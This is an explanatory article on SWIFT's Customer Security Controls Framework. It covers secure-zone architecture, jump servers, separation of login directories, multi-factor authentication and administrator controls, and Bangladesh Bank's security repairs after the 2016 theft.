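The bank should log connections through the firewall and review the firewall's rules at least once a year. Rules tend to accumulate because staff open ports for projects or repairs and don't close them afterwards. An annual review could catch a rule added by an intruder too late, since the Dhaka thieves needed only about a year from their first emails to the theft. Staff who read the logs have a better chance of finding such a rule sooner.

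Anyone who administers the firewall can open the zone, so SWIFT wants administrators to reach network devices through a separate management network and to log in to the firewall with accounts that do not depend on the corporate directory. Bottomline notes that v2026 also requires multi-factor authentication when administrators access firewalls externally.

### The internet

Control 1.4 restricts internet access from machines in the zone, and ideally they have none. Securitm's copy of the control forbids general browsing and email from the zone. Staff download security updates on a machine outside the zone and bring them in by a secure transfer. If a system in the zone needs the internet, it goes through a proxy, an intermediate server that inspects the content and allows only listed addresses. Only the system in the zone may start the connection. The jump server gets no internet access.

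The rule about who starts the connection would have done little to stop the malware in Dhaka from sending its hourly reports, because malware of this kind normally starts the connection itself and its traffic looks like an ordinary outgoing request. The list of allowed addresses would have stopped the reports, because the thieves' server would not have been on it. Blocking internet traffic makes a remote intruder's work harder, but the malware already had its instructions and could have gone on deleting debit confirmations without sending reports.

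### The virtualisation platform

Many banks run their servers as virtual machines, several of which share one physical computer and are managed by software called a hypervisor. Anyone who controls the hypervisor can generally read or alter the memory and disks of all its virtual machines without passing through the zone's firewall. The firewall may also be one of those virtual machines. If a bank's SWIFT server and mail server share a hypervisor that the office administrators manage, an intruder who gains an office administrator's privileges can bypass the zone's boundary.

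Control 1.3 requires a bank to secure its virtualisation platform to the same level as physical systems. The v2022 text on Securitm applies the control to platforms that host the interfaces, the jump server, operator PCs or firewalls. According to the Secure Controls Framework, SWIFT had extended the control's title and wording to include cloud platforms by v2025.

### A dedicated PC in the zone

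SWIFT allows operators and administrators to enter the secure zone in three ways. The simplest is to use a PC inside the zone that is reserved for SWIFT work. If an operator opens a fake job application on an office computer, the malware in it does not infect the SWIFT PC, and a keylogger on the office computer does not capture the SWIFT password.

The separation depends on the network as much as on the PC, since a locked SWIFT room in Dhaka did not keep the thieves out. A dedicated PC does not protect against a dishonest operator, or against malware that arrives on a USB stick or in a software update. SWIFT reduces the USB risk a little by barring interface makers from designing products that depend on external ports, except for maintenance and for normal operations such as logging in with a USB token. The main drawback is that operators need a second computer, and administrators who look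 after many systems have to go to a particular desk for this one.

### The jump server

A jump server lets operators use the SWIFT systems from their ordinary PCs. The operator opens a remote desktop session on the jump server, which runs the SWIFT software. The PC receives a picture of the screen and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. It has no direct network connection to the messaging interface, so malware on it cannot scan the SWIFT servers or attack flaws in their software.

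Everybody who uses this route passes through the same jump server, so SWIFT sets strict rules for it. The rules appear in v2022's control for customer connectors, which Securitm also reproduces. The bank removes unnecessary software, restricts risky activities such as email, admits only authorised operators and keeps logs. Administrators should have a separate jump server with multi-factor authentication, because they can change the systems, while operators can only use them. A bank with one jump server for both groups can instead give administrators temporary access, subject to approval, and record what they do.

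The operator's PC remains exposed to the office network and perhaps to the internet. An intruder who controls it can watch the screen and record the password as the operator types it. A second login factor prevents the intruder from logging in with the password alone, but the intruder can still wait until the operator has logged in and then take over the open session, because the jump server receives the intruder's keystrokes just as it would the operator's.

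Other controls limit the damage. Control 2.6 protects the connection against eavesdropping and tampering, and Securitm's text extends this to any intermediate machine. SWIFT requires interfaces to lock inactive sessions and to let a bank restrict transactions, for instance by having a second person approve each message or by refusing messages outside business hours. Under a two-person rule, an intruder has to control two operators' sessions. A limit on hours would have hindered the thieves, who sent their orders as the Bangladeshi weekend began, though they might have been able to change it with an administrator's rights.

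### The browser interface

The third way in is through a web page. The operator uses a browser on an ordinary PC to connect to a web server in the zone. The bank keeps this server logically separate from the messaging interface. The page offers only the application's functions, such as entering or approving a payment, and administrators may not use this route to manage the operating system. IBM's *Environment protection*, part of the documentation for its SWIFT software, lists the same three routes.

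A stolen browser session is therefore less useful to an intruder than a stolen administrator's session on a jump server, but for sending a false payment it may be all that the intruder needs. The browser on the operator's PC may also visit other websites, and a malicious page or attachment could compromise the PC between two payments. For this reason control 1.4 also covers the internet access of the PC, although the PC is outside the zone. SWIFT accepts any of these arrangements:

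- The operator browses the internet on a remote desktop or virtual machine, away from the PC's own system.
- The PC reaches only listed websites, through a proxy that inspects content.
- The PC reaches any website that is not on a maintained list of forbidden ones, through a gateway that inspects content.

These measures differ in how much protection they offer. A list of forbidden sites can block only those already identified as bad, and the link that the thieves sent to Bangladesh Bank in January 2015 might well have been too new to be listed. Inspecting the downloaded file might have caught the attack. A remote desktop is stronger because a malicious page runs on another machine. Securitm's text also suggests having operators connect through a jump server without internet access and adding multi-factor authentication.

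### Working from outside the building

Staff on call at night or working from home connect to the bank's own network through a VPN, an encrypted connection that requires a login. From there they enter the zone by the same routes as staff in the office. In v2022, SWIFT recommends multi-factor authentication for the VPN and requires the bank to consider what other protections it needs given its risks, such as virtual desktops, leased lines or a jump server solely for remote staff.

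The weakness of connecting through a VPN is that an intruder who controls an administrator's home laptop can send commands over the same connection. A virtual desktop helps by keeping the work off the laptop, but the intruder can still see the screen.

### A payment order's route into the zone

Most payment orders at a commercial bank start in the bank's payment software rather than with an operator typing a SWIFT message. When a customer asks the bank to pay a supplier abroad, the software checks the balance, debits the account and composes the order. It then passes the order to a middleware server, which queues it until the next system is ready. The order crosses the firewall on an approved connection and enters the messaging interface, which either waits for an operator's approval or sends it on automatically, depending on the bank's settings. The communication interface then transmits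 it over SWIFT's network, authenticated with the keys in the hardware security module.

An intruder who can insert an order into this chain before it reaches the firewall does not need to enter the zone. The firewall lets the order through because it comes from an approved address, and the messaging interface treats it as the bank's own. At a bank that sends thousands of payments a day, operators cannot closely examine each one. The zone then protects the systems that send the order but not the order itself. Elevate Consult writes that attackers responded to stronger zones by moving to neighbouring systems such as middleware, although it names no case.

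The v2022 text of control 2.4, again on Securitm, covers the last part of this route, between the SWIFT systems and the "first hop", the first back-office application they exchange data with. An attacker there might read or alter orders in transit, inject new ones, or set up a machine that impersonates the bank's payment system. SWIFT's suggested remedies include two-way TLS and Local Authentication (LAU). With two-way TLS, the machines at both ends of a connection prove their identity with certificates and encrypt the data they exchange. With LAU, the sending system uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and the receiving system checks the code, which no longer matches if anybody has changed the message. LAU does not hide the content, so the bank has to combine it with encryption.

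When a message passes through a middleware server, TLS protects each leg of the route separately, so an intruder on the server could change a payment order while it waits in the queue. A Local Authentication (LAU) code can travel with the message to the messaging interface and reveal the change, as long as the middleware server does not hold the key.

### What control 2.4 requires in v2026

The first mandatory phase of control 2.4 reaches further into existing set-ups than BDO's emphasis on new connections suggests. Akram, in *SWIFT CSCF v2026 Control 2.4A*, an article for the security firm Foregenix, sets out the minimum:

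| What connects the zone and the back office | Status in v2026 |
|---|---|
| Bridging servers, such as middleware and file-transfer servers | Mandatory |
| Data flows between bridging servers, or between them and the zone, without end-to-end protection | Mandatory |
| New direct connections between the zone and a first hop | Mandatory |
| Older direct connections between the zone and a first hop | Advisory, tentatively until 2028 |

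The delay therefore applies to older *direct* connections. A bank that has sent its orders through the same middleware server for ten years has to protect that server now. Bottomline lists the same three mandatory items and adds that a bridging server must meet thirteen other mandatory controls, including those on administrator accounts, internet access, security updates, passwords and malware. Multi-factor authentication is not among them, which is surprising for a server that can hold payment orders in readable form, although a bank can still require a second factor.

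SWIFT had planned roughly this order since at least v2022, when it said it would start with the middleware servers, then cover their connections to the SWIFT systems, and finally the connections to the back office. Starting with the middleware servers makes sense because one server may carry the traffic of many applications. The order also postpones the connections that are hardest to change, since old payment software may not support modern encryption. In the meantime, SWIFT advises banks to reduce the risk of injected messages and impostor machines by other means, such as network restrictions.

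A bank has to know about its connections before it can protect them. Bottomline reports that banks had to document their back-office data flows in 2025 and must still show the inventory in 2026. The misclassified bank in Elevate Consult's example had not documented a nightly script or a file-transfer program that its treasury team had set up to feed a reporting tool. A strict firewall makes such omissions harder because each connection across the boundary needs a rule, but a script may use a connection that the bank opened for something else.

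Even full compliance leaves the system where a payment order originates unprotected. BDO notes that the back office is typically outside the programme's scope. In another Foregenix article, Akram explains that an application that only generates payment instructions and hands them to an existing messaging interface can remain outside, unless it shares a host with a component in scope or can manage SWIFT transactions independently. If an intruder creates a false order inside the payment software, the software encrypts and authenticates it like any other. The messaging interface then receives an order that did come from the right sender's system, as the New York Fed did in 2016. Only a check on the payment itself, such as a limit on its size or a comparison with the customer's instructions, is likely to catch it.

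### A zone for customer connectors

Many users have no messaging interface, only a customer connector such as a file-transfer program. An intruder who controls the connector can also submit false payments, so control 1.5 requires a similar zone around it. SWIFT calls this control "almost a copy" of 1.1 in the v2022 text on Securitm.

The zone contains the connector, the jump server, and any dedicated operator PCs and hardware security module. The rules for firewalls, allowed traffic and test systems are the same as for a SWIFT zone, and the user can again extend an existing protected area. The control also applies to banks with full SWIFT installations if they run a customer connector outside their SWIFT zone. Otherwise a bank could protect its messaging interface but leave a second way of sending payments on the office network.

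SWIFT made control 1.5 advisory in v2022 and said it expected to make it mandatory in the next version. Bottomline now lists it as mandatory for architecture type A4. It advises customers to put the connector server in its own VLAN "and/or" use a firewall that blocks all but the expected devices. A VLAN alone would not meet the v2022 guideline, which calls for a stateful firewall at the boundary.

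It is less clear whether the smaller client connectors, which became mandatory components in v2026, need a zone as well. usd AG's *Update to the SWIFT Customer Security Controls Framework* (2025) lists fourteen mandatory controls that cover customer connectors under v2026, but control 1.5 is not among them. Elevate Consult also counts fourteen, specifically for client connectors. The most likely reading is that a connector running on a server needs its own zone, while a client program must meet the fourteen controls wherever it runs. A user could meet all fourteen while running the program on the same network as its office computers.

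## Keeping operator credentials apart from the corporate directory

The firewall and the jump server limit which machines can connect to the secure zone, and the login system controls which people can use it. If the SWIFT systems check logins against the corporate directory, an intruder who has taken over that directory can create a valid account and use the jump server like any operator. SWIFT's guidelines therefore call for a separate login system for the zone.

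### The rule

The rule has three parts in CSCF v2022, which Securitm reproduces:

- Systems in the zone use a different authentication system from the rest of the organisation. SWIFT gives the example of servers that belong to a directory service for the zone and not to the corporate one.
- Systems outside the zone do not store or use passwords or other login secrets that work inside it, whether in plain text, encrypted or hashed. Encrypted back-up files are exempt.
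- Administrators of the firewalls around the zone log in through a system in a secure zone, not through the corporate login.

The wording about a separate directory is in control 1.5, also on Securitm, which is nearly identical to control 1.1 but applies to customer connectors. Control 1.1 has much the same effect because it sets conditions for any bank whose login system is outside the zone.

SWIFT's definition of the corporate login system includes LDAP and RADIUS, two standard protocols for checking logins, as well as identity providers and multi-factor authentication services. A bank that has replaced Active Directory with a cloud login service therefore has to keep its operator credentials separate from that service too. SWIFT's risks for control 1.5, as listed on Securitm, include a compromise of the corporate login system and "credential replay", in which an intruder captures login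 data and reuses it.

A hash is a scrambled form of a password that lets a computer check what the user types without storing the password itself. The ban has to cover hashes because a thief who copies them can test huge numbers of guesses without touching the bank's systems again. Some Windows login methods also accept the hash in place of the password.

The exemption for encrypted back-ups makes sense only if the bank keeps the decryption key somewhere safer than where it keeps the back-up. A back-up of the zone's directory contains the hashes of all its passwords, and an intruder who finds the back-up and the key on the same office server can read them.

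The ban on *using* zone passwords outside the zone is harder to meet, because an operator who reaches the jump server from an ordinary office PC types a zone password on that PC. SWIFT qualifies the ban with "to the fullest extent possible", which leaves room for this.

### When the login system can be somewhere else

SWIFT accepts a login system outside the SWIFT zone in two cases. One is a directory in another secure zone with similar controls. A bank that already has a protected zone for all its payment systems can run one directory there and use it for SWIFT as well. An intruder in the office network still has to break into that zone to reach the directory. But an attacker who takes over the directory can get into both zones, and its administrators gain power over the SWIFT systems even if they normally manage other systems.

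In the other case, the corporate login only filters connections. Staff log in to a gateway with their office accounts, and the gateway lets approved people through to the zone's boundary. Those accounts can't log them in to the jump server, so they log in again, either through a separate system in the zone or on the SWIFT component itself.

SWIFT also describes an "alternative implementation", in which the zone shares the corporate authentication service and the bank adds other defences. It offers this to institutions with a mature security programme and tells them to consider the effort of running it. The defences it suggests include:

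- placing the authentication service in a secure zone
- limiting trust between the corporate network and the zone
- restricting the access of operators and administrators
- allowing read-only access where possible
- keeping detailed logs and monitoring them centrally

A shared directory looks weak if a bank assumes that a breach has already happened, which BDO says is part of SWIFT's plan for AI-driven threats. There is still a reasonable case for sharing. A large bank may have a team that watches its corporate directory day and night, while a second directory with thirty accounts could go unpatched because it is nobody's main job. But logging and monitoring help only if somebody notices the intruder in time, and the intruders in Dhaka were in the bank's network for about a year.

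If the zone depends on out-of-scope corporate services, such as a directory, SWIFT also requires the bank to make sure that a compromise of those services does not compromise the SWIFT components. An ordinary shared directory makes this difficult because whoever controls it can normally log in to everything that relies on it. The bank would need a check that the directory's administrators cannot override, such as a second login factor run from inside the zone, and adding one would mean building part of a separate login system.

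### Expected, but not an absolute duty

SWIFT expects banks to use a separate directory, but this is an implementation guideline rather than an absolute requirement. SWIFT says its guidelines should never serve as an "audit checklist", so a bank with a shared directory can still comply if it addresses the risk in another way.

Neither v2025 nor v2026 appears to have changed this. The statement of control 1.1 has barely changed since the programme began. It called for a "segregated" secure zone in 2017, according to an overview by the accounting firm PwC, and a "separated" one in v2025, according to the Secure Controls Framework, but is otherwise the same. Limacher (2025), in *SWIFT CSCF v2025 Increases the Pressure*, reports that v2025 introduced no new controls. BDO's account of v2026 covers back-office connections and client connectors and mentions no change to the login rule, and Deloitte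 describes SWIFT's expectations as expanding beyond the secure zone. However, SWIFT can revise its guidelines without changing a control statement, so details of the v2022 wording may since have changed.

The Secure Controls Framework maps control 1.1 in v2025 to one of its own controls, which gives a protected network its own directory service. This mapping is an interpretation, not SWIFT's wording, but it suggests that specialists who compare security standards still understand control 1.1 as calling for a separate directory.

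The rule may not apply to every user. Control 1.5 is missing from usd AG's list of mandatory controls for customer connectors, so a company with only a small client connector might keep the connector in the corporate directory and rely on the other controls.

### One bank and an intruder who controls its directory

Suppose a bank's secure zone holds a messaging interface, a database server and a jump server, all running Windows. One operator enters payments and another approves them, both from office PCs through the jump server. An intruder has become domain administrator of the corporate directory and wants to send a false payment. Assume for now that nobody uses a second login factor, to isolate the directory's effect. The bank could have set up its logins in four ways.

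### Zone servers joined to the corporate directory

An intruder who controls a domain administrator account can log in to the jump server and then to the messaging server without stealing an operator's password, because Active Directory by default makes domain administrators local administrators on every computer that joins the domain. The intruder can also reset both operators' passwords, then enter a payment as one and approve it as the other. The operators would notice when their old passwords stopped working, but over a weekend that might take two days.

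A domain administrator can also install software on the servers through the settings that computers in a domain regularly fetch from the directory. The firewall does not stop this, because it has to let servers joined to the domain contact the directory. Putting a copy of the directory server inside the zone does not help either, since the copies pass changes on to each other.

If a messaging interface keeps its own list of operators, as some do, an intruder who resets a password in the corporate directory does not gain an operator's login. The intruder still has administrator rights on the server that runs the interface, and the malware in Dhaka used such rights to tamper with Alliance Access.

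### A separate directory that trusts the corporate one

A trust is a setting that makes one directory accept logins that another has checked. If the zone's directory trusts the corporate one, staff can use their office accounts in the zone, and the zone's administrators decide what each account may do there. Operators like this because they have only one password to remember.

An intruder who controls the corporate directory controls every office account, including those of the two operators, and can reset their passwords and send the payment. This does not automatically make the intruder an administrator of the zone. But if the SWIFT administrators also use office accounts there, the intruder gets their rights too, and the separate directory gives almost no protection. The bank can reduce the damage by restricting the trust between the two directories so that only named accounts can reach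 named computers, and by giving administrators accounts that exist only in the zone's directory.

Letting operators log in to the secure zone with their corporate directory accounts conflicts with the ban on storing zone credentials outside the zone, because the directory then holds the hashes of their passwords. A bank that does this would have to justify it to its assessor as an alternative implementation.

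The direction of trust between two directories determines which one is at risk. If directory X trusts directory Y, people with accounts in Y can use computers in X.

| Direction | Which accounts work where | What control of the corporate directory gives an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| The zone trusts the corporate directory | Office accounts work in the zone | The access of every office account that the zone admits |
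| The corporate directory trusts the zone | Zone accounts work on office computers | No operator's or administrator's login to the zone, unless somebody uses a zone account on an office computer |
| Each trusts the other | Both kinds work in both places | Everything in the two rows above |

SWIFT recommends limiting trust and gives "one-way trust relationships" as an example, but the v2022 wording does not state the direction. A bank could therefore follow the suggestion and still let office accounts into the secure zone. Trust in the other direction is much safer, but administrators may be tempted to use their zone accounts for office work. If one of them logs in to an infected office computer, the intruder can take the credentials from its memory.

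A bank can also create a two-way trust without intending to, because Active Directory groups domains into a "forest" and the domains in a forest automatically trust each other. If the bank puts its SWIFT servers in a new domain in the existing forest, the forest's Enterprise Admins control that domain along with all the others, even though it looks like a separate directory on a diagram. To separate the zone properly, the bank needs a new forest.

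### A separate directory with no trust

In this design, the zone's servers accept only the zone's own accounts. Even if the intruder resets every password in the corporate directory, none of them will work on the jump server. SWIFT's guideline gives this set-up as its example. A bank with only a few servers can get a similar result by keeping local accounts on each one, provided they don't all share the same administrator password.

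The intruder now has to steal a zone credential, and can use the corporate directory to do it. The operators' office PCs belong to the directory, so the intruder can install a program on them that records keystrokes and captures an operator's zone password at the next connection to the jump server. After capturing the second operator's password the same way, the intruder can enter and approve a payment. The intruder could also get in if an operator has chosen the same password for both accounts, or if an administrator keeps a list of zone passwords on a shared office drive.

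With a separate directory, the intruder can't get the operators' credentials just by changing settings. The intruder has to steal them, which takes time, depends on what the operators do, and may leave traces on their PCs. In this example, separation might delay the intruder by only a day or two, so the separate directory needs other controls to support it.

A dedicated operator PC inside the secure zone keeps an intruder on the corporate network from recording operators' keystrokes, as long as the PC belongs to the zone's own directory. If the bank joins the PC to the corporate directory for convenience, an intruder who controls that directory can install a keystroke recorder on it.

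### A corporate login that only filters

In this design, an operator logs in to a gateway with an office account and then to the jump server with a zone account. The intruder can easily pass the gateway by resetting an approved person's password or adding a new account to the approved group. To pass the jump server, the intruder has to steal a zone credential, as in the design with no trust.

The filter does not protect against someone who controls the corporate directory, but it does keep out an intruder who has only an ordinary clerk's account. When an employee leaves, closing their office account also stops them from reaching the zone. SWIFT requires the gateway to keep connections traceable. Otherwise, the zone's logs would show every user connecting from the same machine.

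The design fails if the jump server relies on the gateway to authenticate users. The corporate login would then grant access to the secure zone as well as filter who can reach the jump server, so an intruder with a compromised corporate account could enter the zone.

| Design | Can the intruder log in with no further theft? | What stays exposed | Standing under the v2022 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
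| Zone servers joined to the corporate directory | Yes, as administrator | Everything | Alternative implementation; hard to justify |
| Separate directory that trusts the corporate one | Yes, as anybody whose office account the zone admits | Operators' access, and administrators' too if they use office accounts | Alternative implementation |
| Separate directory with no trust | No | Passwords typed on office PCs, reused passwords, open sessions | Expected design |
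| Corporate login as filter only | No | The same as with no trust | Accepted exception |

### The second factor

To protect against stolen passwords, control 4.2 requires a second factor when a person logs in to SWIFT applications or the operating systems beneath them, according to Securitm's copy of v2022. SWIFT accepts code generators, phone apps, USB tokens and printed tables of one-time codes. The second factor must come from a different device from the one on which the operator types the password. An app that shows the code on the same PC does not normally count, because whoever controls the PC would have both factors. A bank can still argue for using one device if it assesses the risk and adds protections, such as a PIN to unlock the app.

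A bank must require the second factor at one or more stages of the login, and SWIFT ranks the stages for operators by strength. The SWIFT application itself ranks highest, followed by the jump server and then the dedicated PC. The ranking makes sense because an intruder may get around the jump server, for example from another machine in the zone, but will still face a check in the application. Operating system administrators can meet the requirement at the jump server or the dedicated PC, and the bank may then let them move between servers with passwords alone.

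SWIFT warns that multi-factor systems are "significantly more exposed" if the credentials behind them are outside the secure zone, such as in the corporate Active Directory. If corporate administrators can register a new phone for an employee who has lost one, the intruder in the example can register a phone in the operator's name and receive the codes. SWIFT advises putting the system that checks the second factor inside the zone if possible. A bank that uses single sign-on still has to ask for a second factor, either at the login or later.

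Even a well-placed second factor does not stop an intruder from taking over an open session, and an intruder who watches an operator type a one-time code may be able to use it before it expires. Control 4.2 covers only logins by people, so it does not apply to a program already running on the server with administrator rights.

### Administrator accounts

Control 1.2 limits who has administrator-level rights and when they may use them. The v2022 text on Securitm counts members of the Domain Admins and Enterprise Admins groups among the administrator-level accounts. If a bank joins its SWIFT servers to the corporate directory, every corporate domain administrator becomes an administrator of a SWIFT system, and the bank has to restrict them all "to the maximum extent possible" and log what they do. A separate directory reduces that group to the few people who look after the zone.

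Administrators should use their powers only for tasks that need them, such as installing software, and otherwise work from ordinary accounts. Each administrator has a personal account. SWIFT allows the built-in account, called Administrator on Windows, only for emergencies and tasks that require it. A log entry for "Administrator" does not show who, if anyone, was using the account. A bank can also choose to block the built-in account except in a maintenance mode, so that nobody can use it through a remote desktop.

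The control has a gap where the example bank was weakest. In v2022, SWIFT only recommended restricting administrator accounts on general-purpose operator PCs. An intruder with administrator rights can record the passwords that operators type for the secure zone. A bank could therefore meet the mandatory part of the control even if dozens of help-desk staff could install software on its operators' PCs.

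### Two people for a payment

Control 5.1 requires the bank to have different people submit and approve a payment, according to Securitm. This is meant to prevent one dishonest operator, or someone with one stolen account, from sending money alone. But if both operators' accounts are in a directory that an intruder controls, the intruder can reset both passwords and act as both operators. If the accounts are in a separate directory, the intruder has to steal credentials from two people.

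SWIFT applies the same principle to the people who manage access. One person may not be both the application's administrator and its security officer, and the bank must also separate network administration from operating system administration. The two-person rule must cover changes to access rights and security settings on the messaging interface, the communication interface and the hardware security module. Otherwise, a single administrator could create one account to enter payments and another to approve them.

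The control also limits accounts in the secure zone to people with a continuing need to enter it, a SWIFT requirement that IBM's product documentation repeats in *Logical access control*. Operators get the rights their routine work requires, and any further rights are temporary.

A separate directory makes it harder to remove access when somebody leaves the bank. The personnel department usually tells the IT department, which closes the corporate account and with it access to every system in the corporate directory. The person's account in the secure zone stays open unless somebody closes it too. SWIFT requires banks to revoke access promptly and to review all accounts at least once a year, so a forgotten account could stay open for most of a year until the next review. If the bank also requires a corporate login to reach the jump server, closing the corporate account keeps the former employee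 from reaching it, even while the zone account is still open.

### Tokens and recorded passwords

A hardware token protects an account only while its owner controls it. An operator who leaves a USB token plugged in over the weekend may give a remote intruder the second factor as well as the password. Under Control 5.2, as listed on Securitm, banks must unplug tokens when they are not in use and lock them up or keep them under supervision. The bank keeps a record of who has which token, reviews it at least once a year and takes tokens back from people who no longer need them.

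Banks that manage their hardware security module remotely use a PIN entry device with physical keys that are not assigned to individuals. They keep these keys in a safe and record who takes them out. If someone who had access to a key and knew its PIN leaves, the bank should change the PIN.

Control 5.4 covers written and digital records of passwords. Banks need some of these records because an emergency account is useless if the only person who knows its password is ill. According to Securitm, banks keep each written password in a sealed, tamper-evident envelope inside a safe with an access log. If someone who would not normally have access opens the envelope in an emergency, the bank changes the password immediately afterwards. Digital records need encryption or "obfuscation", and access to them requires a login. Obfuscation is weaker because it only disguises the password, and anyone who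 learns the method can undo it. SWIFT also forbids passwords in scripts and other program code.

The control applies to ordinary accounts as well as powerful ones. SWIFT points out that a thief who finds the passwords to two accounts, one that creates payments and one that approves them, can do damage by using them together. An intruder can learn what is on the system even from an account that can only monitor it.

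Many companies keep passwords in a central password manager that staff open with their corporate login. Such a manager might satisfy control 5.4 for the secure zone's passwords, since it encrypts the records and requires a login. But it stores those passwords outside the zone and gives whoever controls the corporate directory access to them, which control 1.1 is meant to prevent. A bank that reads each control separately could easily miss this conflict. The zone's passwords need to be kept in a separate manager inside the zone or in a safe.

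### Services that hold credentials for the zone

Even a bank with a separate directory and its own password manager may have zone credentials elsewhere, because the machines in the zone need security updates, back-ups, storage, an inventory, and servers that supply network names and the correct time. Banks usually run these services centrally, and several of them log in to the machines they maintain. SWIFT's v2022 guidelines require the bank to analyse the points where such services connect to the zone. The bank must ensure that the services do not store the zone's credentials in any form outside a secure zone. It does not have to buy a separate set of services for SWIFT, and several secure zones may share the same set.

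A vulnerability scanner checks servers for missing updates and unsafe settings. For a thorough check it logs in to each server, often with an administrator's account, so it stores a password that opens many machines. Simonnet (2020), in *Testing SWIFT systems in a more secure world*, notes that some organisations scan the secure zone from outside and does not recommend it. SWIFT permits shared scanners as one alternative, provided the bank monitors the scanner's credentials and checks that they are used only when and where it expects. A midnight login to the messaging server from an office PC, for example, should raise an alert. But if an intruder has taken over the scanner itself and waits for the scheduled scan, the login looks normal.

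A patching server can be as dangerous as the directory even if it holds no passwords for the zone, because the machines install whatever software it specifies and do so with full rights. If corporate administrators run the patching server through the corporate directory, the intruder in the example can send the messaging server a program disguised as an update. A search for stored passwords would not find this route, but it is covered by SWIFT's broader condition that a compromise of a shared service must not compromise the systems in the zone. Back-up software that can restore files can pose the same risk, because anyone who can overwrite a server's files can replace its programs.

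Outside testers also need access. Simonnet, who tests such systems for the security firm WithSecure, found that clear procedures for this were uncommon and that banks often improvised. He suggests either temporary firewall rules that admit only the tester's device or a workstation that the bank switches on only for the test. He prefers testing on a replica of the live system. The replica should have different passwords so that a leak from the test does not expose the real accounts.

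Shared credentials can also change what the bank has to protect. In advice on connecting digital-asset platforms to SWIFT, Akram writes that a platform may come into the programme's scope if it shares credentials or roles with a component already covered. He applies the same reasoning to pilot projects that use production credentials. A bank that lets a trial application use the messaging interface's account may have to secure the application to the same standard as the interface.

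## How banks have built the zone

A bank can build its secure zone in its own data centre or on rented machines in a public cloud, or it can outsource most of its SWIFT connection to a service bureau or to SWIFT itself. The choice determines who holds the administrator accounts an intruder would most want, but the bank remains responsible for meeting the controls in every case.

| | Own data centre | Public cloud | Service bureau |
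|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the zone's directory | The bank | The bank, which also manages accounts in the cloud provider's login system | The bureau |
| Who has administrator rights | The bank's staff | The bank's staff on its virtual servers; the provider on the machines underneath | The bureau's staff |
| What the bank still has to do | Everything | Updates, firewall rules, accounts and SWIFT software | Protect its own PCs and its link to the bureau, decide who may send payments, check on the bureau |

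### On the bank's own premises

A bank with its own zone does not have to give outsiders administrator rights, but it needs people to run the firewalls, directory, servers and SWIFT software. The rules on separating duties prevent one person from doing all of this. SWIFT's *Implement Controls* advises forming a project team from IT, the business, compliance and risk management.

Few banks have described this work in public. The Central Bank of Sri Lanka gives it one sentence in *Information Technology*, a chapter of its report on 2025, stating that it maintained full compliance with the programme. Banks have good reason to say little, since a description of the zone would help an intruder. As a result, there are hardly any public figures for what a zone costs or how long it takes to build.

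### Ten years of repairs at Bangladesh Bank

Bangladesh Bank is the main exception, because the local press has followed its repairs since the theft. In Prothom Alo's *BB vows to adapt 3-tier security to fight heist*, an official said that the board had approved a remediation plan and that the work would take at least six more months. By 2018 the plan had a budget of about 2 billion taka (roughly $24 million at the time) and a deadline of June that year, according to The Daily Star's *Addressing cyber security risks in the financial sector*. The budget was for the bank's security in general, so it does not show what a secure zone costs.

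In 2019 SWIFT signed an agreement to help Bangladesh Bank rebuild its infrastructure (FinTech Futures, *Swift supports Bangladesh Bank network rebuild after 2016 cyberattack*). Hasan (2021) reports in *'Secure' BB vault still vulnerable to cyber heist* that, two years later, the bank's head of IT infrastructure said engineers had completely isolated the SWIFT system from its other networks, including the domestic settlement system whose connection to SWIFT the police had blamed. Hasan also reports that the bank had 65 engineers and 130 programmers for all its automated services.

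A few months later, The Business Standard's *Reserve heist takes BB back to manual foreign payment* reported that the bank had still not rebuilt the system. Both reports can be right. Isolating an old installation makes it harder for new intruders to reach but does not remove malware already there, which is why SWIFT and the New York Fed had recommended a rebuild.

The bank had bought the equipment but said it needed SWIFT's staff in Dhaka to install it. According to a deputy governor, SWIFT wanted a guarantee that the police would not harass its people over the theft, but the police refused. The bank set up part of the system with SWIFT's advice over the phone. It then hired an auditor to check the result within 78 days, but after six months it had no report.

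In the meantime, Bangladesh Bank staff confirmed every payment by email and then by phone. The bank sent 50 to 200 foreign payments a day, and the New York Fed had to assign an official to the confirmations. The Business Standard reported that the New York Fed had begun handling the bank's payments on fewer days and had threatened to stop altogether unless the bank rebuilt by June 2022. On one or two days a week, Bangladesh Bank paid a foreign bank a commission to send its payments instead.

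The phone call was slow, but it may have been better protection against fraud than anything inside the zone. The 2016 thieves controlled the SWIFT server, but with this check in place they would also have had to deceive someone by phone. It matters who makes the call, because a thief can more easily make a false call than answer one to a number that New York already has. Hasan describes the New York Fed confirming the payment with the responsible official in Dhaka, while The Business Standard describes Dhaka calling from a specific number.

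In 2025 the audit firm KPMG inspected Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT server and made 15 observations, according to Bonik Barta's *Bangladesh Bank moves to tighten SWIFT security with AML tools*. Nobody had formally authorised the firewall rules or the design of the virtualisation platform. The bank had not reviewed the risks to the system, and it had no plan for returning to the previous version if a change failed. Bonik Barta reports that the bank has since authorised the rules and the design, drawn up the plan and introduced controls on privileged accounts.

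The new SWIFT system had not gone live when Bonik Barta published its report, ten years after the theft. The bank has also bought software that screens payments for money laundering, which it will connect once the new system is running. A government review committee believes that such software would have blocked the 2016 orders, but this is doubtful. As Bonik Barta describes it, the software compares names, banks and countries with sanctions lists, and the invented payees in Manila would not have been on any. It might have stopped some of the orders by accident because they contained the word "Jupiter", as happened in New York.

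### One published cloud design

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has published a guide to building a secure zone in its cloud. The guide, AWS (2024), first appeared in July 2021 and follows CSCF v2022. It describes what a bank could build, but is not evidence that a zone built this way has withstood an attack. AWS now labels the online edition, including *Requirement 1*, the chapter on the zone, "for historical reference only".

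AWS manages the buildings, hardware and virtualisation layer, while the bank manages the operating systems of its virtual servers, the SWIFT software, updates and firewall settings. AWS's list of the customer's duties also mentions "cardholder data environments", a payment card industry term, so the company probably reused the text from another guide.

The design starts with a separate AWS account for the live SWIFT systems. An AWS account is a container for machines, networks and permissions, and many people may have access to it. Test systems and back-office applications go in other accounts. Policies set above the live account limit which AWS services anyone can start in it, so an administrator cannot add services that do not belong in the zone.

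Inside the account, the bank creates a private network with no gateway to the internet. Each component has a "security group", a stateful firewall that applies to that component alone, and a second set of rules can filter traffic between subnets, the sections into which the bank divides the network. AWS gives an example based on Alliance Message Hub, one of SWIFT's messaging interfaces:

| Component | Accepts connections from | May connect to |
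|---|---|---|
| Alliance Message Hub | The administrator's desktop | The gateway, the message queue and the database |
| Alliance Gateway, the link to SWIFT's network | Alliance Message Hub | SWIFT's addresses and the hardware security modules |
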